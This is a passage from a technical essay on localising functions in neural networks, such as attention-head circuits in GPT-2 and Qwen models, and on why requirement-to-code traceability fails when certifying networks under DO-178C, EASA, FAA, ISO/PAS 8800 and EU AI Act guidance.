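| 21 | Layer 8, head 4 | Layer 10, head 10 | 96.3% |
| 49 | Layer 8, head 0 | Layer 10, head 7 | 90.7% |
| 81 | Layer 8, head 7 | Layer 10, head 5 | 97.5% |
| 343 | Layer 8, head 6 | Layer 10, head 0 | 90.5% |
| 777 | Layer 8, head 7 | Layer 9, head 0 | 95.6% |

The permutation symmetry explains why the head numbers vary within a layer, but not why the last model uses layer 9 instead of layer 10.

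In OpenAI's original GPT-2 small, no pair of heads could redirect the answer, but three heads together could. All three are among the S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. This is compatible with the 26 heads in their circuit because the two studies ran different tests. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, while He and colleagues left the rest of the network running normally and looked only for heads that could redirect the answer.

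The size of the smallest set can also change during a single training run. In the model with seed 21, the success rate of the best pair fell from 95.8 to 93.7 percent in the second half of training, then rose to 96.3, while accuracy on the task stayed above 98 percent. With a threshold of 95 percent, the smallest set therefore grew from two heads to three and then shrank back to two, so reporting only its size would make a small change look large.

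### What it costs to establish a claim about a circuit

He and colleagues also work out how many interventions it takes to establish a claim such as "some set of at most three heads succeeds more than 90 percent of the time". They require that if the claim is false, the procedure accepts it with a probability of at most α. The cost depends on D\*, which measures how much information one experiment gives, on average, for telling the actual network apart from the most similar network for which the claim is false. A procedure that is sure to accept a true claim eventually needs

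average number of interventions ≥ log(1/α) / D\*

where log is the natural logarithm. If α = 0.05 and D\* = 0.01, this is 3.0/0.01, or about 300.

For a claim that some set succeeds more often than a threshold τ, where the best set's true success rate is μ,

D\* = μ log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

If the best set succeeds 94 percent of the time and the threshold is 90 percent, D\* is 0.0102 and the minimum is 293. The procedure that He and colleagues recommend took a median of 1,280 interventions to certify such a claim in a recurrent network. If the best set is closer to the threshold, the cost rises steeply:

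| Gap between the best set and the threshold | Minimum on average | Median number used |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percentage points | 293 | 1,280 |
| 2 percentage points | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 1 percentage point | 5,230 | 22,500 |

If D\* is 0, no number of experiments is enough. Suppose one network contains only h₁ and h₂ from the XOR example, and another contains only h₃ and h₄. They give the same output for every input, so testing outputs can't show which algorithm a network uses. Someone who can see the internal values needs only one run, because for the input (1, 1), h₁ and h₂ are both 0, but h₃ is 2.

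Researchers usually measure success on a fixed batch of prompts and compare the result with the threshold. He and colleagues tested this practice on six GPT-2 models with claims that were false by half a percentage point. The resulting estimate supported the false claim 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000. One reason is that researchers compare many sets, and a set that is slightly too weak can score well by luck. The recommended procedure requires stronger evidence when there are more candidates, and continues testing until it reaches that level of evidence or the budget runs out. It accepted none of the false claims in 3,600 trials.

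They then audited seven chat models with up to 7.6 billion weights on three tasks: the one with two names, naming a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each audit they wrote down the claims, the sets of heads to test and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89 percent of the certified claims, the number of interventions was within the predicted range. All the certified sets also exceeded their thresholds on a fresh sample. The three claims they did not certify were all for the smallest model, where the threshold was 98 percent and the sets succeeded between 98.0 and 98.1 percent of the time.

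These figures leave out the work of finding the sets. The certificates took about 340,000 interventions in total, but the searches and pilot tests before them took about 8 million. The audits also covered only attention heads at the last token, on tasks with short answers and carefully matched prompts. Matched inputs would be harder to construct for a pedestrian detector.

### "Some set suffices" and "no smaller set suffices"

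The claim that some set of three heads suffices is existential, which means that one example proves it. The claim that no smaller set suffices is universal, so every smaller set has to fail. He and colleagues give the costs of both for a model with 336 heads, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which had to name capitals:

- They needed 100 interventions to certify that some set of three heads succeeds more than 90 percent of the time.
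- They needed 800 to rule out every single head.
- They needed 114,148 to rule out all 56,280 pairs.

The last figure is only about two interventions per pair. A pair with a true success rate of 90 percent would fail twice in a row only 1 percent of the time, so two failures are enough to reject most pairs. Only pairs close to the threshold need a long test. The procedure also doesn't have to be stricter for more pairs, because if the universal claim is false, at least one pair works, and the procedure can accept the claim only by wrongly rejecting that pair.

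He and colleagues certified all 118 universal claims they tested. In 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task, they established the exact size of the smallest sufficient set. For naming capitals, the smallest set had three heads in Qwen2.5 0.5B, two in the 1.5B model and three in the 3B model, although all three models were almost always right. An exact size relies on two or three certificates, each with an error probability of up to 5 percent, so the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 15 percent.

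Knowing the exact size of the smallest sufficient set does not show that the set is unique. Even if three heads suffice and no pair does, another set of three might work just as well. A model with 336 heads has about 6.3 million sets of three, so ruling out the others would take more than 12 million interventions, even with only two per set. He and colleagues could show that the sufficient pairs in the GPT-2 models were unique because there were only 10,296 pairs to check.

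### Whether one sufficient set is enough

Someone could argue that localisation fails altogether if its answer is not unique. When an engineer says that certain neurons are responsible for a property, people will usually assume that other neurons are not. If another set passes the same tests, the engineer's claim may reflect only which set the search happened to find. In the XOR example, it would be misleading to name h₁ and h₂ as the place where the network computes its answer. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because both pairs have two neurons. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity can decide between explanations, and ask whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different one.

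The opposite view is that an explanation only has to serve its purpose. Méloux and colleagues also discuss this view and compare it with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe a system with different quantities but make the same predictions. For someone who wants to change a model's answer, one set of heads that reliably does so is enough, even if others exist.

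For other purposes, such as removing a behaviour, finding one sufficient set is not enough. An engineer who disables h₁ and h₂ to stop the network from computing XOR will fail, because h₃ and h₄ still compute it. To remove a behaviour reliably, the engineer would have to disable at least one necessary part of every sufficient set.

Reporting a whole class of circuits is a possible compromise. This works well in the copying task because the circuits share a core that does nearly all of the copying. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. This would work poorly in the XOR network, because the two smallest circuits have no neuron in common. An accurate report would have to name both circuits and state that either is enough.

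Localisation is still possible, but the evidence counts against calling a located part "the circuit" for a behaviour without further support. With moderate effort, an engineer can show that a specific set of attention heads passes a given test on a given kind of input. Showing that no other part of the network could do the same job usually takes far more work. Both claims need new tests after retraining.

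## Where the traceability argument in certification breaks

When engineers certify conventional software, the links between requirements and code support an argument with four premises:

1. Engineers can refine each requirement until code follows from it directly.
2. Every piece of code has a requirement, or a recorded design decision, that justifies it.
3. A missing link reveals a function that someone forgot or that nobody asked for.
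4. Tests based on the requirements exercise the linked pieces of code.

If the premises hold and the tests pass, the engineers have good reason to believe that the software does what its requirements describe and nothing else. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) quotes the DO-178C rule that verification must provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality" as well as show that the program satisfies its requirements. The incubator thermostat meets all four premises, but a pedestrian detector has difficulty meeting each of them.

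### Refining a requirement until code follows

Engineers can refine a requirement for an image-recognition network quite far. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, describe a hypothetical system that finds airport signs with a camera on the aircraft. The system must recognise signs less than 75 metres away, which for the network becomes a requirement to recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels high. The network must also process each image within 100 milliseconds, with a target of recognising more than 95 percent of signs.

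The refinement stops there because a programmer would also need to know which arrangements of pixels count as a sign. The requirement "stop for crossing pedestrians" has the same problem. It might be refined to "report any person at least 40 pixels tall", but the next step would have to be something like "a person is an upright shape with a head above two legs". That definition excludes people in wheelchairs or long coats and includes shop-window mannequins.

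Aravantinos and Diehl argue that this failure is to be expected. If engineers could divide the task into parts simple enough to program, they would program them instead of using a network. Engineers tried to do this in computer vision for decades, and networks then did better with their own decompositions. Aravantinos and Diehl attribute the difficulty to the tasks people give networks, not to networks themselves.

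Engineers can specify some networks' tasks completely. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method for checking a network against lookup tables that already contain the right answers. Software runs the network on every input in a grid and stores every deviation from the tables, so the network and the stored deviations together make no errors on that grid. Nobody has such a table for recognising pedestrians, and it would be too large to work through. Even for colour images of only 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 levels per colour, the number of possible images has more than 118,000 digits.

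Something still has to replace the low-level requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl suggest everything the training software needs to produce the network, which means the training dataset, the architecture and the training settings. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, use the trained network itself. Its arithmetic is simple enough to code directly, so it fits DO-178C's definition of low-level requirements almost word for word. The code can then be traced to the weights, but the missing link is now between the weights and the higher-level requirement, because nobody can read the weights as requirements or show that they follow from "find pedestrians". Dmitriev and colleagues accept this and conclude that a trained network cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives.

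### Justifying every weight

An engineer could link every weight in a pedestrian detector to the requirement to find pedestrians, which would leave no gaps in the traceability table. But an engineer could also link every weight in a bicycle detector, or any other network, to the same requirement, so a reviewer learns nothing about the network from a table completed this way.

A more detailed version would link each weight to the training images that influenced it most, which the training software could record automatically. Aravantinos and Diehl reject this as useless in practice. If the record for one weight listed three photographs of pedestrians and one of a lamppost, a reviewer would still not know what the weight does or why the requirement needs it. They compare this to code generators, programs that write other programs. Reviewers also need an argument before they trust generated code,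 but they can read that code, unlike the weights.

The rejection depends on the claim that nobody at the time could interpret the role of a single neuron. Goodfire's measurements have since weakened that claim, at least for language models. But they don't make the links to training images adequate for traceability, because a list of influential images shows how a weight got its value but not what the weight now does.

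Missing links also no longer reveal forgotten requirements. When the thermostat's programmer forgot the rule for a failed device, no line of code implemented it. If engineers forget people in wheelchairs, the detector has as many weights as it would have otherwise and still gives an answer for every photograph of a wheelchair, though the answer may be wrong.

Unwanted functions are just as hard to see. In conventional software, engineers can link unintended behaviour to something identifiable, such as particular lines of code. In a learned system, it may instead come from the training data, according to the talk abstract *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*. For example, if most of the pedestrians in the training photographs are on zebra crossings, the detector might report a pedestrian at an empty crossing, and a reviewer couldn't discover this by looking for code that no requirement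 calls for.

### When one test exercises everything

Under DO-178C, engineers ask two questions about their tests. Do the tests cover every requirement? And do those same tests execute all the code? The second check is called structural coverage, and it can expose functions that nobody asked for. Suppose a programmer left this line in the thermostat after a trade fair:

```
    if mode == "DEMO": return "On"
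```

No requirement mentions a demonstration mode, so no test based on the requirements makes the function return "On" here. A coverage tool would report the unexecuted line, and someone would have to explain or delete it.

Nothing similar happens in a neural network, because every input passes through every layer. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input covered 100 percent of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer make the same point in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, arguing that each input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

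This coverage can miss an error in the network that calculates the distance between two numbers. Suppose the network's second neuron computes max(0, 3x₂ − 3x₁) instead of max(0, x₂ − x₁). For the input (5, 3), the program executes every multiplication and still gives the right answer, 2. Coverage is then complete, so it gives the tester no reason to try (3, 5), for which the network would output 6 instead of 2.

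For the most critical software, engineers use a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a branching statement can change the outcome by itself. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) points out that one test satisfies MC/DC if the neurons use a smooth function such as the arctangent, because the code has no branches. The paper calls MC/DC intractable for networks with rectifiers, because the number of possible branch combinations doubles with every neuron.

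The second claim seems too strong. MC/DC doesn't require every combination, and a rectifier has only one condition, so the tests only need to make each neuron's sum positive once and negative once. The bigger problem is that passing these tests would establish very little. A photograph of a man in a coat might switch a neuron on and one of an empty road might switch it off, so both branches would count as tested although neither photograph showed a wheelchair.

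Researchers have also proposed measuring neuron coverage, which is how many neurons a set of tests activates. This works in the two-neuron example because only inputs such as (3, 5) activate the faulty neuron, and they reveal the error. In a large network, the same neuron may respond to coat collars and traffic cones, so a cone can make it count as covered even if no test includes a collar. If a neuron stays inactive throughout the tests, the engineer doesn't know which requirement lacks a test, or whether to write a new test or remove the neuron. Slides from the US standards institute NIST (2023) describe neuron coverage as an indirect measure and call for coverage of the input space instead.

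Tests can still cover the requirements, but choosing the tests is harder. Engineers can derive thorough tests from a formal specification by dividing the inputs into classes that should produce the same behaviour. *RBT4DNN* (2025) explains that this specification is difficult to write for inputs like images. Without it, someone has to decide whether adults, children and people in wheelchairs are separate classes.

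### Judging the effect of a change

If a hospital wants the incubator to warm up during start-up, an engineer can follow the link from rule 3 to a single line of code and then to its tests. Suppose a revised requirement for the detector adds people on electric scooters. The engineers collect new photographs and retrain the network, which can change every weight. Retraining can even move the same function to different attention heads, as seen in the five versions of GPT-2. Every earlier test result is then in doubt, including the results for adults on foot in daylight.

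Cheng and colleagues measured how much a safety property can differ between networks trained on the same data. Their networks suggested motions for a car on a motorway from 84 predictors, such as the positions of nearby vehicles. If there was a vehicle on the left, a network was never supposed to suggest a large leftward velocity. The researchers turned each network into a set of equations and inequalities, and used them to calculate the highest such velocity over all permitted inputs:

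| Network | Highest leftward velocity with a vehicle on the left |
|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s |

The labels presumably give the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. The velocity was more than four times as high with 25 neurons per layer as with 20. The table has only one network of each size, so it can't show whether the difference comes from size or from chance in training. Either way, approval of one network would be no reason to approve the next.

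This kind of calculation is a good replacement for structural coverage when engineers can write the property as a formula. They can write "a vehicle on the left" as a condition on a few of the 84 predictors, but they have no such formula for "a pedestrian in the picture". The calculation covers every permitted input, whereas tests cover only a sample. For a 4 × 60 network, Cheng and colleagues ran out of time looking for the exact maximum velocity, but in about three hours they proved that the velocity never exceeds 3 m/s.

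### Links from neurons to features

Cheng and colleagues proposed linking individual neurons to the conditions that activate them, as a substitute for tracing requirements to code. In a pedestrian detector, one neuron might be linked to "wheelchair wheel" and another to "face". This comes closest to the classical trace because each link ends inside the finished product. If the labels were complete, a reviewer could notice that no neuron responds to wheelchairs, or that one responds to the date printed on the photograph.

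Cheng and colleagues could only partly achieve this with the methods available in 2017, such as deconvolution, which works backwards from an activation to a pattern in the input. Methods have improved greatly since then, but a better label would still describe only what activates the neuron. The engineer would also need to intervene on the neuron to show how it affects the output, test whether other neurons could do the same job, and repeat all this work after retraining.

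Even a complete set of labels would not refine the requirement. If a neuron detects wheels, someone still has to argue that the network combines wheels, faces and other features in a way that finds pedestrians. Cheng and colleagues don't rely on the labels for that argument; they add the kind of calculation described above to check safety properties, and separately check that the training data contain no examples of dangerous driving.

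### Links from requirements to data

Aravantinos and Diehl turn to the training data, which people can inspect. Linking each photograph directly to the requirement would be too coarse. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in towns, every photograph shows a town, so the link would not justify including any particular one. They therefore put a "domain coverage model" between the two, which lists the situations the requirement includes, such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Engineers link each photograph to an entry in the list, and each entry to the requirement.

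The list needs the right level of detail. An entry such as "street" is too broad to reveal a gap if it covers thousands of photographs, while "roundabout in snow at dusk with a cyclist" may be too narrow for anyone to collect enough examples if it covers only one. Aravantinos and Diehl don't specify how broad or narrow an entry should be, and expect engineers to adjust the list after seeing the data. They also limit their proposal to a fixed dataset, although carmakers usually keep collecting photographs.

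A later version of the airport-sign detector shows how such links work. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) tagged simulated images with the airport, weather, time of day and camera position, and wrote a tool that links the tags to written data requirements. The tool's table lists 228 images for fair weather, 108 for rain, 96 for fog and 48 for snow. These counts add up to 480, but the counts for the four times of day add up to 552, so at least 72 images seem to have no weather tag. An engineer can find this gap from the links alone, as with the missing line in the thermostat example.

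The table is less useful for checking combinations of conditions. The data requirements list three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and three ranges each for distance, height and sideways position, which makes 1,296 combinations. There are 552 images, so at least 744 combinations have none. The data doesn't have to cover every combination, but a reviewer can't tell from the separate totals whether any image shows snow in the afternoon.

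The most serious objection came from an anonymous reviewer whose report Aravantinos and Diehl published with their preprint. The reviewer found that the links to data give no confidence that the trained network will fulfil its high-level requirement. For example, a photograph of a wheelchair in the training set doesn't show that the network learned to recognise wheelchairs.

Aravantinos and Diehl's account of ordinary traces suggests the reply that a trace never proved correctness. A programmer can write "LLR-5" beside a line of code that does the wrong thing, and the trace still exists. On this view, the reviewer expects more from data links than anyone expects from a code comment.

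The reply is fair about proof, but it overlooks that the comment lets a reviewer compare LLR-5 with the line beside it and see that the line is wrong. With a data link, the reviewer can check only that the photograph shows a wheelchair, and the photograph is not part of the finished detector. Reviewers can therefore still use data links to check for forgotten situations, but not to check the product itself.

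Tests have to make up for that loss, and the same list of situations can help organise them. If the detector finds 48 of 50 people in wheelchairs in new photographs, that is direct evidence about the network, and it is easier to interpret than an overall score that those 50 people hardly affect.

### Links from each version to the last

Aravantinos and Diehl propose recording the engineers' decisions about the architecture and training settings. Engineers arrive at both by trial and error, so often the only available justification for a network is that it did better than the one before. The team would choose one metric, store every version of the network and link each new version to the previous version's score. The metric can reflect the requirement, for instance by penalizing a missed pedestrian more than a false alarm. If the team changes the metric later, it has to recheck the whole chain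 of versions.

The reviewer who objected to the data links called this an excellent combination of design and testing traceability. It preserves the engineers' reasons, which the finished weights don't contain. It also requires the team to show that a change helped, which they might otherwise assume.

However, an improvement in the metric can hide a loss. Suppose the old detector finds 950 of 1,000 people on foot and 9 of 10 people in wheelchairs, and the new one finds 970 and 4. The overall rate rises from 95.0 to 96.4 percent, so the record justifies a version that misses most people in wheelchairs. A metric with a separate minimum for wheelchairs would prevent this, but only if someone had thought to include it. Another reviewer complained that the preprint describes what a metric should be like without proposing or testing one.

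Aravantinos and Diehl also admit that a developer could cheat by delivering the last version and claiming it was the first attempt. Requiring teams to start from an approved list of simple networks would not stop them from leaving out the versions in between. Limiting each step to one new layer might stop them, but some designs only become useful after several layers are added. A complete history could also reveal trade secrets to other companies working on the same car or aircraft.

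### Software that needs fewer links

Dmitriev and colleagues avoid the traceability problem by starting with Level D software, whose failure would do little harm. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements or source code at this level, so if the trained network counts as low-level requirements, nobody has to trace its weights. Their tables show that only nine of the 43 verification objectives apply at Level D, and they conclude that a network can meet all the relevant ones.

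Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction of DO-178C supports the main claim. Level D still requires links from the high-level requirements to the system's requirements and to the evidence about the program. These links don't extend into the network, so the weights don't prevent anyone from establishing them.

A project can easily meet the objective of linking high-level requirements to system requirements in name only. In the workflow of Dmitriev and colleagues, one set of requirements serves as both, so the objective counts as met automatically. Holloway and Graydon explain that the check matters because software can satisfy its high-level requirements and still fail at its intended function if those requirements don't match what the system needs.

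The requirements for airport signs contain a possible mismatch between the system level and the network level. If a sign is 10 pixels high at 75 metres, it is about 38 pixels high at 20 metres. The system requirement still covers the sign at that distance, unless it falls outside the permitted viewing angle, but the network's requirement stops at 30 pixels. The numbers in the case study are arbitrary, so this is not a fault in a real product, but engineers can find mismatches of this kind by comparing the two levels.

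The result also depends on how engineers classify the weights. DO-178C has a category for data files that change a program's behaviour without changing its code, and weights seem to fit it. But developers who use the category have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, even at Level D. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, so they don't use the category. Because developers can avoid this task by classifying the same weights differently, meeting the objectives is weak evidence that anyone has dealt with the underlying difficulty.

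With so few links, tests have to provide most of the evidence. For the Level D sign detector, Dmitriev and colleagues sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements, and reviewers checked that every requirement had at least one image. The network found more than 99 percent of the signs in a set of simulated images and about 50 real ones. This score is probably too high, because the team had studied failures on the simulated test images and retrained the network until it met the target. False alarms also don't lower the score, since it is only the share of signs found, although separate tests included images without signs.

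The approach has worked outside research. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA approved a method for Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, to show compliance for a Level D network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Engineers already knew how to specify the network's task because it replaces a conventional algorithm, which needs much more computation. A pedestrian detector that only alerts an attentive driver might also have low criticality, but one that decides when to brake would not.

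At Level C, low-level requirements have to be traceable to high-level ones. For a version of the sign detector that can brake the aircraft, Dmitriev and colleagues used two networks with different architectures, trained on images from different flight simulators. A conventional program blocks the output if the networks disagree about the kind of sign or its position. The team counts five of 23 objectives as justified by this redundancy, though its table names only four:

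- identifying low-level requirements that come from design decisions
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones
- covering the low-level requirements with tests
- executing every statement of the code in tests

The second network makes a fault less dangerous if the two networks fail on different images, but it doesn't supply any of the missing links. Both datasets have to meet the same requirements, so if the requirements leave out a kind of sign, both networks may miss it and the monitor will find no disagreement. The monitor also checks position only loosely. It accepts two boxes if their shared area is at least 0.32 of their combined area, which for boxes of equal size means an overlap of just under half of each box. The team chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95 percent of the time.

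Cofer recommends monitors that don't use a second network. In one demonstration, a network steered a taxiing aircraft by estimating its distance from the centre line. The team deliberately trained it only on morning images, then ran it in the afternoon. Monitors based on GPS, inertial sensors and conventional image processing detected the danger and slowed or stopped the aircraft. The network could still contain unintended functions, but the monitors limited the harm.

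Cofer asks whether engineers can always build a monitor that is easier to verify than the network. They can for the centre line, because GPS measures the aircraft's position independently. For pedestrians, radar could detect some obstacles that the camera network misses, but a monitor that noticed every missed pedestrian would itself have to detect pedestrians.

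## What certification guidance asks for and where attribution fits

Aviation regulators are drafting guidance before anyone can explain every weight in a neural network. They acknowledge that classical traceability does not extend inside the network, and their draft guidance focuses on how engineers developed the network and how well it performs.

### The rules in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules first and will adapt them to individual areas of aviation in a second proposal. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, was published in November 2025 and covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public could comment until March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet answered the comments. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA told the trade press that the assurance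 it requires will depend on the AI's level of authority and its effect on safety.

EASA also publishes concept papers, which give applicants objectives to work towards while the rules are unfinished. EASA warns that the 2024 edition, Issue 2, is not yet definitive guidance. It published a draft of Issue 3 on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. The draft (EASA, 2026) adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit knowledge) and systems that may operate with no person present.

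A concept paper can still bind an applicant through a special condition, which is an extra requirement for products that existing rules do not adequately cover. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition that requires applicants to comply with every applicable objective in the first concept paper.

Industry is drafting its own standard, which the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and the American body SAE International calls ARP6983. If European and American regulators accept it, it could serve the same purpose for neural networks as DO-178C does for conventional software. The standard missed a June 2026 target, and in late October EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft due on 31 December.

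The first edition of the standard will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before installation, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. It will also be limited to systems that the safety assessment puts at Level C or below, which excludes Levels A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA, too, will initially refuse networks at those two levels. These limits might therefore allow a network that points out the runway to a pilot, but almost certainly not one that lands the aircraft unaided.

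When an applicant proposes something that existing rules do not settle, the FAA and the applicant agree on a solution for that project and record it in an issue paper. The FAA's 2024 roadmap recommends starting with low-criticality functions. It also says that certification will require showing that AI decisions are traceable to requirements, but does not yet prescribe how. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, concludes that aviation still needs new standards and certification processes for AI.

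### Tracing how the network came about

EASA's central idea is learning assurance, the planned work of showing, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting network should meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and handle inputs it has not seen before.

Aircraft engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements down the left side and the matching tests up the right. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe a W, which adds a second V for learning. For a runway detector, the steps are roughly these:

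1. Engineers set the network's requirements and its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it has to work.
2. They collect and label images, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose the metrics, architecture and settings, and train the network.
4. They test the trained network on the images set aside for that purpose.
5. They convert it for the aircraft's computer and test it again, because the conversion can change its outputs.
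6. They check independently that the team used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.

The records for one requirement might look like this:

```
REQ-12    Find the runway from 3 km away in daylight, with or without snow
DATA-12   Images 20,001 to 24,000, with their sources and label checks
RUN-41    Architecture, settings, random seed and software versions
MODEL-41  The trained weights, with a checksum
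BUILD-41  The converted weights, compared with MODEL-41
TEST-12   Results of BUILD-41 on 1,500 new images covered by REQ-12
```

The checksum is a short code calculated from the weights. An auditor can use it to confirm that the aircraft has the right version. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA similarly expects the documentation to let someone trace each version of a model from the raw data through the training runs to the installed product. If the detector misses runways in snow, an engineer can go back from BUILD-41 to DATA-12 and may find that half of the "snow" images show wet concrete.

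These links are about the network's history. Nothing in the example connects REQ-12 to a neuron, and none of the provisions that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe calls for such a connection. SAE International and EUROCAE say that the low-level design a machine develops is "not directly traceable to functional needs". In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also acknowledges that engineers may be unable to describe a model's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements.

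The operational design domain partly fills the gap. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft Issue 3, reports that EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can tell whether an image lies within the conditions for which the team trained and tested the network, even if they can't tell which requirement a weight serves. This approach relies heavily on the description of those conditions. Stefani and colleagues (2026) explain in a paper about collision avoidance that applicants have to demonstrate that their coverage of the domain is complete.

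EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the network might do on new inputs than in its tests. One standard limit, Hoeffding's inequality, needs only the number of test images n and an accepted risk δ of being wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

If the detector makes 100 errors on 10,000 images and δ is 0.05, the true error rate is at most 1 percent plus 1.2 points, or 2.2 percent. Calculating this doesn't require looking inside the network. But the images have to be independent random samples of those the detector will process in service, so 10,000 frames from 20 landings would not qualify. The calculation also doesn't bound the error rate under a rare condition that makes up a tiny part of the sample.

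### Explanations for pilots and for engineers

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results. Which information is relevant depends on who is asking.

Operational explainability is for the people who use the system. A pilot seconds from touchdown can't study a saliency map, so the detector might draw a box around the runway and show a warning, such as "low confidence: glare", when the pilot should stop relying on it. Development explainability is for engineers and certifiers, who need enough technical detail to find faults and justify the network's behaviour. Accident investigators need similar detail, so EASA also expects systems to record data in operation.

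Development explainability is the closest EASA comes to asking what happens inside a network. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention several possible methods, including heat maps for vision systems, rules extracted from a network and architectures that are easier to interpret. They add that EASA expects further safety measures to reduce the remaining risk when engineers can't fully understand the model's internal logic. An applicant can therefore seek approval with a network whose parts nobody has explained, if something else, such as an independent monitor, limits the harm.

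The attribution methods are useful here for finding faults. If a heat map highlighted a simulator's logo, the team would go back and check its training images. But an applicant might wrongly submit convincing heat maps as evidence of correct behaviour. An assessor can guard against this by asking for the baseline and for a test on altered images that could have contradicted the map.

### A network that recommends cruising levels

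The FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace shows what a regulator has accepted in practice. It covers Recommended Cruise Level, the altitude adviser mentioned earlier, which pilots can ignore. Collins and the FAA chose a Level D function so they could work out what evidence a network needs without putting anyone at serious risk.

Collins first submitted a white paper describing the network's architecture, intended use and operational design domain, how the team had collected and prepared the training data, and which tools and settings it had used for training. The paper also gave test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper that applies to several of its technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for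 particular kinds of equipment. Although the network was only a small part of a larger program, the FAA made no concession for this.

The approval covers a method of showing compliance, not an installed product. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that existing processes can certify new kinds of algorithm if applicants supply enough data and analysis. That conclusion is reasonable for this network, because engineers can use the conventional algorithm the network replaces to calculate the right altitude for as many test flights as they like. No such algorithm exists for runway photographs, so people have to label them with the right answers.

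For later projects, the FAA wants evidence about the finished network, and it worries that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process. It has described six characteristics for which applicants should write requirements. The examples in the table apply them to a runway detector:

| Characteristic | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Precision | The estimated runway corners lie within 3 pixels of the labelled ones |
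| Behaviour | The detector reports a runway on an approach, and none over a motorway |
| Expected error | The average error on new images is at most 2 pixels |
| Level of confidence | The team can state this average with 95 percent confidence |
| Sensitivity | A 1 percent change in brightness moves no corner by more than a pixel |
| Data completeness | The data cover every permitted runway width, distance and kind of weather |

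None of the six definitions refers to components. Sensitivity comes closest to attribution because it resembles a gradient, but the requirement limits sensitivity over the whole domain, while a gradient measures it for only one image.

The FAA counts a network's output as intended behaviour if the input is inside the operational design domain and as unintended if it is outside, regardless of how the network produced the output. Suppose a detector finds runways in ordinary daylight partly by responding to a logo in the images. The images are inside the domain, so the outputs count as intended, although nobody wanted the detector to use the logo. The test for expected error will catch this only if the test images lack the logo. Otherwise the team needs a separate requirement that forbids the detector from using it.

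### Cars and the EU AI Act

Carmakers have had comparable guidance since December 2024, when the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a supplement to ISO 26262 on AI safety in road vehicles. Engineers derive safety requirements for the AI system and its datasets, then combine tests, safety analyses and monitoring on the road in an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assurance case gives them more freedom than a table of links. They can include a finding about a neuron as evidence, but the assurance case does not require one.

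The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Annex IV lists the contents, including the system's version, its general logic and main design choices, the origin and preparation of the training data, and signed and dated test reports. The annex also mentions "the relevance of the different parameters". The legislators seem to have meant a description of the main inputs and settings, because the phrase appears among the design choices, next to what the system is designed to optimise. A strict reader could, however, take it as a demand to explain every weight.

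An amending law has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. For aircraft and cars, the Act leaves the details to each sector's own rules. EASA proposes to bring the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on documentation, into aviation through NPA 2025-07.

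### Proving a property without locating it

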